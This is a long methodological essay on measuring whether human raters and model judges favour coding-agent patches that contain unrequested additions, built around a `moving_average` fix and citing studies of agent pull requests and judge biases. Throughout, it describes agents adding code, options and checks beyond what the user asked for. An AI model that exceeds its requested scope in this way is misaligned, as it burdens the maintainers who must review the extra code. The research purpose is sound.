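Raters need to see the user's full request, word for word. If the screen shows only "Two improvements to `moving_average`", the rounding option looks like something the user asked for. Raters should also be able to open the rest of the project, where they might find that callers never pass a window of zero or that every chart already rounds its labels.

Programmers usually review a patch as a *diff*, a view that marks the lines it removes and adds. The diff makes the difference in size obvious. The one-line fix removes one line and adds one, while the expanded patch removes three and adds eight. In a view of the whole file, a rater might not notice the additions among several hundred lines. The diff, with the whole file one click away, is the better default for programmers because it resembles what they see at work.

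Someone who doesn't read code may need to see the running product, where an addition can be completely invisible. Both `moving_average` patches put the missing point back on the chart, and they look identical until somebody enters a window of zero or turns on rounding. With an addition such as a new export button, the rater sees the benefit but none of the code that someone will have to maintain. A study that uses both views should report the results for each separately, because raters who saw only the chart were judging something different from raters who saw the diff.

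A rater can learn from the agent's report about additions they would otherwise have missed. If the study leaves the report out, a preference for the minimal version might disappear only because some raters no longer know that anything was added. Most users of coding agents receive some kind of report, so the main comparison should include one.

The main comparison should leave out any statement of scope above the patches, such as "The user did not ask for input validation or rounding", because it could sway raters just as a boundary written into the request could. Showing the statement to a random subset of raters would still be useful. If the preference rate is 64% without the statement and 50% with it, some raters who didn't see it may have chosen without noticing that the rounding option was unrequested, or those who saw it may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. To distinguish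 these explanations, researchers can ask raters who didn't see the statement, after they have chosen, "Did either patch contain anything the user did not ask for?" If nearly all of them name the rounding option, a failure to notice it can't explain much of the drop.

The effort of review is the hardest thing to reproduce. A maintainer who merges eight lines has to read them and take responsibility for them, but a rater with a fixed payment per pair can skim both patches and pick the one that seems to offer more. Showing an estimate, such as "Review time: 1 minute or 4 minutes", would draw attention to the effort without requiring any, and the estimate might be wrong. It would be better to have raters do some of the review. Before choosing, they could say what each patch returns for a window of zero, which requires reading the code. This may also lead them to notice that the window check is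 useful, so it could raise or lower the preference rate. Comparing these raters with others who chose without the exercise would show whether a preference for additions depends on not having to read them.

### Ties and the order of questions

Some raters won't care which patch they get. Suppose that 35 out of 100 prefer the expanded version, 25 prefer the minimal one and 40 have no preference. If raters can answer "no preference", the expanded version's share is 35 of the remaining 60, or 58%. If they have to choose and the 40 pick at random, its share is about 55%. But if 30 of the 40 pick it because it looks like more work, its share rises to 65%. A forced choice can therefore make a preference look weaker or stronger than it is among people who have one.

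The main question should offer "no preference" and "I can't judge" as separate options, so that raters who think the patches are equally good aren't grouped with those who don't understand the code. A summary can easily hide these answers. In one case in the study by Cao and colleagues, five of the seven raters chose the same answer and two abstained, but the agreement score is 100% because it counts only the raters who made a choice.

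Raters may also press a "no preference" button just to get through a tedious task quickly. The study can check how often they do this by including a few pairs in which one patch plainly fails to restore the missing average. A rater who chooses "no preference" on one of these pairs probably isn't reading. These pairs don't count towards the preference rate.

The general question should come first. If raters have just said that the one-line fix is easier to review, they may then choose it overall to be consistent, or because the question made them think about reviewing. This is a form of *anchoring*, in which an earlier answer shifts a later one towards it. The more specific questions can follow in random order, and raters shouldn't be able to go back and change their overall choice.

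Hsee's dinnerware experiment had this problem. Students who saw both sets were asked which one they would pay more for before they named their prices. Students who saw only one set couldn't answer that question, so the two conditions differed in more than the number of sets. The extra question may have led some students to adjust their prices to fit their first answer. But it can't explain the effect in general, because a reversal also appeared in one of the ice cream experiments, which didn't include the question.

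A study can measure anchoring directly by giving a random quarter of raters the specific questions first. If their preference rate is 52% and everyone else's is 64%, thinking about review effort and scope has probably changed some choices. The 64% is still the better estimate of what ordinary preference data would contain, since the raters who produce it don't usually answer those questions beforehand.

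Each rater also needs to see the patches in a separately randomized order. Cao and colleagues list a single order for each of their human cases, which suggests that all seven raters saw the same answer first. If so, a 5–1 vote in one case could partly reflect which answer came first.

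## Choosing human raters and testing for expertise effects

A student, a programmer who has never seen the charting library, and the library's maintainer could all judge the two `moving_average` patches differently. Expertise can mean programming skill, knowledge of the library, responsibility for maintaining it, or experience reviewing AI output, so calling the last two raters "experts" wouldn't explain why they differ from the student or from each other. No published study appears to have tested how any of these kinds of expertise affects the preference for unrequested additions, so the predictions below are hypotheses.

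### Four kinds of expertise

*Programming skill* probably makes raters more selective without changing their average preference much. A skilled programmer can see that a window of −1 gives nonsense in the one-line version, and so has a reason to want the check, but also knows that anyone who needs rounded averages can round them in one line, which makes `decimals` less attractive. A novice who can't judge either addition may simply choose the output with the longer report. Skilled raters may also welcome some tidying. Mittal and colleagues found that code clarity influenced developers' choices between edits more than model judges' choices, and suggest that developers treat an edit as a chance to improve the code. But they didn't compare skilled programmers with novices.

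*Knowledge of the project* should lower the preference for generic safeguards in particular. A rater who knows that the settings page already rejects a window below 1 has little use for a second check. If they also know that several users have asked for rounding, `decimals` will look better to them than to a rater who doesn't know the project.

*Responsibility* should lower the preference for additions in general, because the maintainer, unlike other raters, has to look after the extra code. This is the clearest of the four predictions, though a maintainer who answers the complaints about confusing crashes would also benefit from the window check.

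*Experience reviewing AI output* could make raters more or less sensitive to unrequested additions. A reviewer who has spent a year deleting needless checks from agents' patches may spot them at once and resent them, while another may be so used to them that they no longer stand out.

### The same pairs for every group

Every group should judge the same pairs, including the control versions. If maintainers dislike all long patches, for example, they will choose the expanded version less often than novices do, and researchers will need the longer control to tell that length was the reason. Polish can also influence experts. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for long survey articles, gives evidence that headings and section titles partly influenced experts' judgments of content.

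Maintainers usually have skill, knowledge and responsibility all at once, so comparing them with novices can't show which one matters. A better design recruits maintainers from two projects and has all of them judge pairs from both. These preference rates for the expanded version are invented:

| | Pairs from project A | Pairs from project B |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of A | 44% | 60% |
| Maintainers of B | 58% | 48% |

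A's maintainers are 14 points below the visitors on A's pairs, and B's maintainers are 12 points below on B's pairs. The average, 13 points, estimates the effect of judging one's own project. Averaging cancels out any general difference between the two groups of maintainers and any difference between the two sets of pairs.

This still doesn't separate the effect of knowing the project from the effect of being responsible for it, but researchers can assign a little of each at random. They can pay a random half of the outside programmers to spend an hour fixing other bugs in the project before they judge anything. Separately, they can tell a random half that they will have to make the next change to whichever version they choose, and then require them to do so. An hour of practice and one follow-up change are much less than years of maintenance, so a small effect here wouldn't rule out a large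 one among real maintainers.

Job titles and years of experience are poor measures of skill, so raters should also do a short task. Mokhova and colleagues gave candidates eight pairs of snippets, asked which had more comments, more modules or higher computational complexity, and accepted only people who got everything right. That filter suits a study that needs only experts, but a study of how expertise affects ratings has to keep the people who score badly and use the score in the analysis. The task could ask raters to predict what an unfamiliar function returns and to find a planted bug. A few questions about which parts of the project handle certain jobs would measure knowledge of the codebase. Public records of merges and reviews can replace self-reports of responsibility. Where agents' patches are labelled, these records can also replace self-reports of experience with AI output.

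Training raters first can remove the difference between novices and experts that the study is meant to measure. In *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning* (2025), four graduate students and four professional developers reviewed 100 pairs of programs after a refresher on coding standards. The refresher helps if the aim is to apply one standard, but in a test for expertise effects it would teach novices what experts are supposed to value. Four people per group are also too few for a comparison.

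The time raters take is worth recording, but a faster rater isn't necessarily careless. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes a useful precedent in which 48 experts and 174 juniors rated short research proposals and reported their confidence, their familiarity with the topic and whether they had seen the idea before. Judging by the paper's figures, experts took very roughly two minutes per proposal and juniors three. The experts may have skimmed or needed less time.

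The same study had about three expert ratings per proposal and 21 junior ones. Because the groups differ in size, comparing their majority verdicts could show an expertise effect even if experts and juniors had the same preferences. If every rater has a 60% chance of choosing the expanded version, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time, and a majority of 21 will choose it 83% of the time. The comparison should therefore use individual choices. The number of raters each group needs depends on the size of the difference worth detecting.

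### Did the rater notice the addition?

A rater who picks the expanded patch may not have noticed the `decimals` option. Asking about it after every pair would teach raters to look for extras, so the question must come after the last pair. Participants in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) likewise rated all the answers they saw before marking the ones they thought an AI had written. They could reread the answers while marking them, but raters here should answer from memory about the final pair, because rereading would let them find an addition they had missed.

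The screen hides both patches and asks the rater to describe how they differed. It then shows a list of possible changes, some real ("an option to round the results") and some false ("results saved for reuse"). The false ones correct for guessing. If a share $h$ of raters tick the real change and a share $f$ tick a comparable false one, the share who actually noticed is roughly

$$\frac{h-f}{1-f} = \frac{0.80-0.20}{1-0.20} = 0.75,$$

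for invented rates of 80% and 20%. This assumes that raters who missed the addition tick real and false changes equally often.

Noticing an addition is still not the same as liking it. Two more questions help: whether the user asked for the option, and whether the rater would keep it or delete it before merging. For someone who chose the expanded version, the answers suggest the following:

| Noticed? | Thinks the user asked for it? | Keep or delete? | Likely explanation of the choice |
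|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | – | length, polish or the report |
| yes | yes | keep | misread the request |
| yes | no | keep | liked the addition |
| yes | no | delete | chose the patch for another reason |

People do sometimes invent reasons for a choice they have already made, so "keep" is weaker evidence than it looks.

Raters who notice additions probably differ from the others in skill and patience. Suppose 75% of raters noticed the addition and 55% of them chose the expanded patch, while 91% of those who missed it did so. The overall rate is then 64%. To test whether noticing caused the difference, the software can highlight the lines that appear in only one patch for a random half of raters, without saying whether anyone asked for those lines. If the rate in that half falls to about 55%, noticing the addition makes raters less likely to choose the expanded patch. If it stays at 64%,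 the raters who missed the addition would mostly have chosen the expanded patch even if they had noticed it.

Highlighting also affects the comparison between groups. If maintainers notice 95% of additions and novices notice 50%, the rates in this example give 57% for maintainers and 73% for novices. Both groups respond identically to what they see, so the 16-point gap comes from what they notice, though it could be mistaken for a difference in taste. Highlighting the lines for everyone would close the gap.

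### What reviewers and maintainers reject

Evidence from real projects is the nearest thing to a test of responsibility, but it says surprisingly little about scope. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a manual review of agent patches in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its runs passed the tests that the projects' developers had written. METR's staff then examined 15 patches and judged none of them ready to merge. METR's *Research Update* gives these shares of patches with each fault:

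| Fault | Failed the tests (11 patches) | Passed the tests (4 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

None of the categories covers unrequested additions. The most common faults in the four patches that passed were omissions, with all four lacking tests and three lacking adequate documentation. Both projects have high standards for tests and documentation, so these count as implied by convention, and a patch without them is incomplete rather than minimal.

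The review does contain an example of unrequested code. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version has three checks on the types of its inputs, while the human version has none. The agent also wrote a branch for a count of zero just after a line that guarantees the count is at least one, so the branch can never run. In METR's scheme, such code fits only under "other code quality", a catch-all category.

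The reviewers in 2025 weren't maintainers of the two projects. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for those projects. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. As mentioned earlier, they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, after adjusting for noise in their decisions.

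A maintainer who rejected a patch could give one of three main reasons: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was too low. An unrequested refactor that broke other code would come under the second. An unrequested option could come under the third, if the maintainer minded it. METR charts the reasons for each model but has no category for scope, so we can't tell from either METR study how many rejections were about additions. The maintainers also judged one patch at a time and weren't given the same fix without the additions for comparison.

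Studies of rejected *pull requests* (changes submitted for a project to accept) count something close to scope, such as unwanted features. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) classified 562 agent-written pull requests that projects hadn't merged. Only 24 were classified as unwanted features, while 142 duplicated existing work, 99 failed automated builds or tests, and 228 never received a meaningful human review. Excluding those 228, unwanted features were the main reason in 7% of cases. The 24 are themselves a mixture, since the examples include a complaint about having too much to review and a change that newer work had already replaced.

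Size also accounts for few rejections in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), where three of 92 rejected agent pull requests were oversized and eleven were passed over for alternative solutions. In the sample from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), every pull request rejected for its size came from an agent. Larger changes were also slightly less likely to be merged across the 33,596 pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues examined. If you pick one merged and one unmerged request at random, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time. But larger changes are often for harder tasks, which could explain the whole difference.

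In the logs, maintainers rarely give unwanted extras as the main reason for rejecting a patch, but this doesn't show that they like additions. They could still prefer the smaller patch whenever they have the choice. A maintainer who dislikes an added option may ask the agent to remove it and then merge the rest, or may accept it reluctantly, and neither case is logged as a rejection.

### Crowd workers, experts and models in 2023

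An early comparison of different kinds of raters used general questions instead of code. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 questions, some about 100 words long and others about 50. Some versions contained deliberate factual or language mistakes. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 "experts", GPT-4 and Claude-1.

They summarised the choices as Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores on another scale, so the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one answer beats the other. For the correct answers, the results work out as follows:

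| Judges | Long answer | Short answer | Implied chance that the long answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 1091 | 970 | 67% |
| Experts | 1162 | 1029 | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 1482 | 1096 | 90% |
| Claude-1 | 1320 | 1052 | 82% |

The paper calls the experts the least biased toward length, based on how the judges' decisions varied with answer length, but its ratings don't support that very well. The twelve versions form six long–short pairs, and in five of them the rating gap was larger for experts than for crowd workers. The experts judged only 200 comparisons, so I wouldn't conclude that they liked length more, but the paper gives no good evidence that expertise removes the preference for length. The longer answers may also have contained more useful detail.

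The groups differed more clearly in how they rated answers with errors. Crowd workers rated long answers with several major factual errors above short correct ones (1025 against 970), while experts rated them below (892 against 1029). This fits the idea that expertise helps people notice what is in an output, even if it doesn't change how much they like longer outputs.

However, Wu and Aji defined an expert as someone with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The questions needed no specialist knowledge, so the experts may just have read more carefully than the anonymous crowd workers. The crowd interface made workers wait 20 seconds before each answer, but it didn't make them check facts. The two models are also long out of date, so their results aren't a guide to how current models judge.

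### When raters disagree

In the same study, crowd workers and experts agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08. Low agreement is common in preference studies, including among experts. Mokhova and colleagues had three programmers rate each pair of working snippets on a six-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Two raters of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 points when the snippets differed in their comments. Two people picking points at random, with every point equally likely, would differ by about 1.94 points on average.

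The programmers may still have been answering consistently, since someone who always wants more comments and someone who never does will disagree on nearly every pair, however carefully they read. A 64% preference rate for the expanded patch is ambiguous in the same way. Two different raters agree 54% of the time ($0.64^2 + 0.36^2$) whether every rater picks the expanded patch 64% of the time or 64% of raters always pick it and the rest never do.

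The way to tell these apart is to ask the same rater again. If everyone leans equally, raters agree with their own earlier choice 54% of the time, and if they form fixed camps, they always do. More generally, if $p_i$ is the probability that rater $i$ chooses the expanded version, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others}).$$

With 80% self-agreement and 54% agreement with others, the variance is 0.13. It would be 0 if all raters had the same preference and 0.23 if each rater always repeated their own first choice. Raters may remember their first answer, so the repeat should come several days later, with the positions of the patches swapped.

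METR ran a partial version of this check by adding 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged to the maintainers' review queue. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. But the person who reviewed a patch may not have been the one who merged it, and project standards may have changed since, so the 32% rejection rate reflects both inconsistency and real differences of opinion.

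The baseline also affects the main result, because METR divides the acceptance rate for AI patches by it. In METR's example, a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. But with only 47 patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate anywhere from 62% to 42%.

Some disagreement among experts reflects different standards. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts who judged long research reports agreed on 55.0% of labels. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to citations. A study with a single expert can't reveal such differences. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) collected 135 choices between web interfaces from one specialist. That specialist's verdicts on individual runs barely agreed with those of model judges (a kappa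 of 0.08 for the judges' output scores). The specialist may have seen faults that the models missed, or may just have had unusual taste. Zhu and colleagues had much the same problem, with only three developers comparing working patches.

Researchers usually handle disagreement by taking a majority vote or having people talk until they agree. Discussion works well for factual labels. The two annotators who classified rejected pull requests for Ehsani and colleagues raised their kappa from 0.55 to 0.91 after discussing and refining the categories. But discussion would ruin preference data, because a maintainer who talks a colleague out of liking `decimals` has changed the preference the study is measuring. Majority votes can also erase important differences between annotators, as shown in work by Davani and colleagues that *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites. For example, if a group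 split 64 to 36 over the rounding option, a majority vote would record only a win for the expanded patch.

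## Running the same pairs through model judges

Model judges can compare every pair of patches under several instructions for a small fraction of the cost of human raters. They should get the same material as the raters: the user's full request, both diffs, the agents' reports and, where it fits in the prompt, the rest of the project. Their verdicts show whether they agree with the raters and how much the wording of the instructions changes their choices.

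### Orders, repeats and model families

For each pair of patches, the procedure is:

1. Open a new conversation and give the judge the request and one pair, labelled "Patch A" and "Patch B".
2. Ask which response to the request is better, and allow "no preference" and "can't judge" as answers.
3. Swap the two patches and ask again in another new conversation.
4. Run each order several times, say five.
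5. Do the same with judges from at least three model families.

Judging each pair in a separate conversation prevents the model from confusing one pair with another. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) had models review eight submissions per conversation, and one reviewer attributed an inconsistency to the wrong submission.

The rate for each order should appear next to the average, because a judge that always picks Patch A averages 50%, the same as a judge with no preference. Dropping the pairs on which a judge changes its verdict when the order changes exaggerates preferences. Suppose a judge picks the expanded version in both orders for 30 pairs out of 100, picks the minimal version in both orders for 10, and changes its verdict for the other 60. The preference rate for the expanded version is 75% if those 60 pairs are dropped, but 60% if they are kept and each is counted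 as half a choice for each version.

Repeats matter most when the two patches are closely matched. In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in Java projects and tested whether GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could tell them from historical ones. Shown one patch of each kind, the judges picked the historical one as more realistic in only 51.6% and 52.1% of comparisons. When a judge labelled the same single patch three times, any two of its labels agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. When the patches in a pair swapped positions, the judges chose the same patch as before in 68.4% and 64.3% of cases.

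More repeats can't replace more judges or more pairs, though, because fifty verdicts from one model on one pair show only how that model judges that pair.

Using judges from several model families also guards against bias towards a judge's own style. Both versions in a pair have the same author, but if a GPT model wrote the additions, a GPT judge may rate them higher because it would have added the same things. To measure this bias, a model from a different family can write the additions for half of the tasks.

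### The instruction as an experimental factor

A judge's standard comes partly from its prompt. The MT-Bench prompt, for example, includes "level of detail". Even prompts meant to be impartial differ. Mittal and colleagues told their judges to consider "relevance, accuracy, and style" when comparing code completions and chat answers, but listed no such factors for code edits. Because a model judge's preference rate depends on its instruction, the study should vary the instruction deliberately while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

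| Instruction | Added to the question | What the preference rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | nothing | the judge's default |
| Completeness | "A more complete response is better." | whether the judge counts additions as completeness |
| Scope | "The response should contain nothing beyond the request." | whether the judge recognises additions and acts on the instruction |

The neutral rate is the one to compare with the human result, because the human raters answer the same question. The other two rates help interpret it. A judge might choose the expanded version 80% of the time under the neutral instruction and 83% under the completeness instruction. By default, that judge behaves almost as if it had been told that more is better. If the scope instruction lowers its rate to 15%, developers can correct the preference with one sentence. If the rate stays at 75%, the judge either can't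 identify the additions or disregards the instruction. Asking it to list everything in the patch that the user didn't request would show which.

Instructions don't always work. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length hardly changed its verdicts on speech recordings, as mentioned earlier. But a few words in the prompt can also change verdicts a great deal, as Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found with pairs of programs or tests in which one was correct and the other faulty. They left the code alone and added a note about each answer to the prompt, always favouring or singling out the first one. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on code repair:

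| What the note says about the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct |
|---|---|---|
| no note | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| a refined revision of the other answer | 84.0% | 67.5% |
| follows an expert handbook | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| extended and highly detailed | 69.2% | 81.3% |

A note that makes the judge favor the first answer raises accuracy in the middle column and lowers it in the last one. The label "refined" made this judge more likely to choose an answer, and "extended and highly detailed" made it slightly less likely to. The notes labeled an answer as longer whether or not it was, so the result doesn't show how the judge reacts to actual length. A larger GPT judge was also sensitive to such notes, and its accuracy on unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when the prompt described the correct answer as containing rich formatting and trivia.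 If that description were accurate, it would be some reason to mark the answer down, but it was unrelated to the tests.

The words "minimal" and "expanded" therefore must not appear anywhere in the judge's prompt, including file names. An agent's report can also act like one of these notes, but it should stay because it is part of the output. The version with the short report shows how much the report affects the judge's choice.

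In the audit, one general-purpose Qwen configuration gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs, often writing until it ran out of space. A study needs to count these failures for each version and order, because the remaining verdicts may come from the easier pairs. Zhao and colleagues also used a prompt in which the judge writes its own solution before comparing the answers. This may help it catch bugs, but it's risky in a study of additions, because a judge that puts a window check in its own fix may mark down the one-line patch for lacking one.

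### Requirements that only the judge can see

A judge might choose the expanded `moving_average` patch because it wrongly concludes that the user asked for the window check or that the fix is incorrect without it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found many similar errors. They took over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models whether the code met the written requirement. The models couldn't run tests. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest also asked for a corrected program if the answer was no.

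GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, when it had to answer only yes or no, and 87.9% with the longest prompt. On HumanEval, another such collection, the figure rose from 26.2% to 73.2%. The other four models also rejected more correct programs on both collections under the longest prompt, though the change was sometimes small (58.5% to 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MBPP). The longer prompts also led GPT-4o to accept fewer buggy MBPP programs, from 19 under the yes-or-no prompt to almost none.

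Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half claimed the logic was wrong. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task, the error most likely to look like a preference for additions. Some rejections may be fair, because a reference solution can fall short of a vague task description. But that can't explain why the rejection rate more than doubles when only the prompt changes.

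To test whether this happens with the matched pairs, researchers can show the judge each version separately, in a new conversation, and ask whether it fulfils the request, yes or no. If the judge answers no for 30% of minimal versions but only 5% of expanded ones, much of its apparent preference for additions may come from misreading the request. The main comparison should use a single answer format. Running a subset of pairs with and without a required explanation would show whether explaining changes the preference rate as well as the error rate.

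Judges can also misjudge correctness because of how code looks. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of superficial change, such as different variable names, comments or formatting, in five programming languages. Every judge scored some altered programs too high and others too low. Having the judges write test cases before scoring did not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that redundant code can sway a judge even when it changes nothing.

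These results show how redundant code affects correctness scores. They don't predict whether a judge would prefer the `moving_average` patch with an added feature, but they do show why the longer and polished controls have to go through the judges too. A judge may react quite differently from a human rater to three extra comments, so the human results for the controls can't be used to correct the judge's results.

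### Scores from reward models

For a reward model, the result for a pair is the difference between the two versions' scores:

$$\Delta_i = r(\text{request}_i, \text{expanded}_i) - r(\text{request}_i, \text{minimal}_i).$$

If the model scores each output separately, position can't affect the result, and the same input normally gets the same score, so swaps and repeats are unnecessary.

Recording each difference only as a win or a loss would discard its size, which matters for training. Suppose the differences for three pairs, each with a different kind of addition, are +0.2, +0.1 and −1.8. The expanded version wins two of the three, but the average difference is −0.5 because the third addition lowers the score so much. Training a language model on these scores would weakly encourage the first two kinds of addition and strongly discourage the third. The study should therefore report both the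 share of positive differences and the average difference for each kind of addition.

Reward models score on different scales, so a difference of 0.5 may be large for one model and trivial for another. Dividing each model's score differences by the standard deviation of its differences on a common set of ordinary answer pairs makes the averages roughly comparable. To compare them with human log-odds, researchers would need to fit the scale using real human choices, since a model's predicted probabilities may be too close to 0 or 1.

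Input limits also need checking. The two reward models that Mittal and colleagues tested accepted only about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, and some specialised judges had similar limits. Accuracy usually dropped when the input was cut to fit. Skywork Critic, a large specialised judge, matched 49.4% of developers' choices between code completions when the whole input fitted and 31.8% when it was cut. An expanded patch is more likely than a minimal one to exceed the limit, and the cut may remove the addition itself.

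### Pairs with known answers

A judge that shows no preference between the versions may be indifferent to the additions or unable to read the code. Pairs with a clear right answer help distinguish these cases. One such pair compares the one-line fix with a broken expanded version, which has the window check and `decimals` but lacks the `+ 1`, so it still returns only 3 and 5. A judge that picks the broken version either missed the bug the user reported or gave the extras more weight than fixing it.

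Another pair sets the one-line fix against a working version with obviously useless helpers:

```python
def _total_of_run(values, start, window):
    return sum(values[start:start + window])

def _divide(total, count):
    return total / count

def moving_average(values, window):
    return [_divide(_total_of_run(values, i, window), window)
            for i in range(len(values) - window + 1)]
```

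This behaves exactly like the one-line fix. Nobody gains anything from a function that divides one number by another.

The idea comes from Qi and colleagues, whose two judges couldn't tell planted bugs from historical ones. This could have meant that the patches were alike or that the judges were poor at spotting artificial code. To find out which, they took 100 pairs, added unnecessary helpers, redundant wrappers or odd comments to the patch with the planted bug, and checked that the bug still behaved the same way. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, making 200 comparisons per judge. GPT-5.6-Terra now picked the clean historical patch in 184 comparisons, or 92.0% (95% confidence interval 87% to 96%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 169, or 84.5% (78.5% to 89.5%). Both exceeded the 80% threshold the researchers had set in advance.

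These judges can clearly detect useless code. But they were asked which patch looked more realistic, and a judge could identify the helpers as artificial and still rate the patch containing them as better organised. The added code was also meant to be conspicuous. A rounding option looks like something a real programmer might write, so a judge that detects `_divide` may still accept `decimals`. In the rater experiment, raters should answer the same question about the known-answer pairs as about the others.

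The smaller patch is the right answer in both of these pairs, so a judge that always picks the smaller patch would pass. Catching such a judge requires a third kind of pair, in which a one-line patch fails to restore the missing average and an expanded patch restores it.

A judge that fails these pairs can stay in the study. Its preferences matter if developers use it to create training data, even when those preferences come from poor reading. But its results should be reported separately, because they can't show how a competent judge would rate the additions.

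### Thirteen judges and real developers' choices

Mittal and colleagues made the broadest comparison of model judges with developers on code. In each of three settings, they collected about 500 cases in which a developer had picked one of two models' outputs. The settings were completions that an editor suggests while someone is typing, chat answers to programming requests, and edits to code that the user had highlighted. Thirteen judges then compared the same outputs. Seven were general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four were trained specifically for judging, and two were reward models.

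According to the paper, the best judges matched developers' choices 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. The best match rates were 68.1% for completions, 67.4% for chat and 56.1% for edits, each from a different judge. These figures leave out every pair on which the judge's verdict was unusable or changed with the order of the two outputs. The paper's other accuracy figures appear to count those pairs as errors. If so, the best judge for chat, Atla Selene 1, gave a consistent verdict on only about 36% of the pairs. The 56.1% for edits is based on roughly 285 pairs, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 50% to 62%. It is also the highest of 13 results, so some of its lead is probably luck.

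No judge could have reached 100%, because even other people didn't always agree with the developers. On 30 examples per setting, the majority vote of a group of annotators matched the developer's choice 83.3% of the time for completions, 70.0% for chat and 66.7% for edits. With so few examples, the true figure for edits could be between about 49% and 81%.

To find out what drove the choices, the researchers listed ten qualities for each setting, drawing on a language model's suggestions and three engineers' comments. GPT-5.1 then marked which output in each pair had more of each quality. A logistic regression estimated how strongly each quality predicted the developers' choices, and separate regressions did the same for each judge's choices. The gap for a quality is the judge's coefficient minus the developers' coefficient. For GPT-5, the gap for clear and detailed code explanations in chat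 was +0.355. Having the better explanation multiplied an answer's odds of winning by a factor 1.43 ($e^{0.355}$) times as large with GPT-5 as with the developers.

In chat, four judges gave explanations significantly more weight than developers did. This result does not fully support the paper's conclusion that judges prefer longer explanations and developers prefer shorter ones, because the regression measured clarity and detail rather than length, and both groups may have liked explanations, with judges liking them more.

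For edits, the judges gave less weight to clear code than developers did. The researchers suggest that judges mainly check whether an edit makes the requested change "correctly and minimally". That would count against the idea that judges reward additions more than people do. However, their example of clarity is replacing `a = len(u)` with a descriptive variable name and a comment, which is polish rather than a new function. The pattern also didn't hold for every judge, as Skywork Critic gave clarity significantly more weight than developers did.

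Some of the other qualities are closer to unrequested additions. One for chat contrasts making only the requested change with offering a full redesign, and another contrasts updating only the login code with refactoring everything. The paper's list of 35 significant gaps for individual judges includes neither of these, nor does it include following instructions strictly or avoiding superfluous content in edits. The results for completions hint that some judges may favor additions more than developers do, since two judges gave significantly more weight than developers to flexible, general code. The paper's example is a loading function that offers a choice of file format instead of reading only CSV files, which is much like adding `decimals`.

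These hints are weak because the researchers made 390 comparisons, testing 13 judges on 30 qualities. Even if no judge differed from the developers, about 20 comparisons would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The actual number would probably be higher, because the test for individual judges treats the developers' coefficient as exact, although it is also an estimate from about 500 choices.

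Like other results from logs of past choices, these are also only correlations. GPT-5.1 may, for example, have seen more clarity in whichever code had fewer bugs. Each reading has a matched pair that would test it:

- The polished control against the minimal version tests whether developers value clearer names and comments more than judges do.
- The expanded version with a long report against the same version with a short one tests the claim about explanations.
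- The minimal version against one with only an unrequested refactor tests whether developers see an edit as a chance to improve the surrounding code.
- The minimal version against one with only `decimals` tests whether judges overvalue flexibility.

People and judges both need to see all of these pairs, and the judges need the same neutral instruction for each kind.

### Scoring scope directly

Asking a judge to score how well an output keeps to the request seems like a simple alternative to comparing two versions. Schmalbach did this in a study of how people assign work to coding agents. The agents did ten small tasks in a purpose-built TypeScript project. They received either an ordinary request or a "delegation contract", which stated the goal, what to leave alone, which files the agent could change and what evidence it had to report. All 64 runs passed hidden tests, and no agent changed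 a file outside the permitted set.

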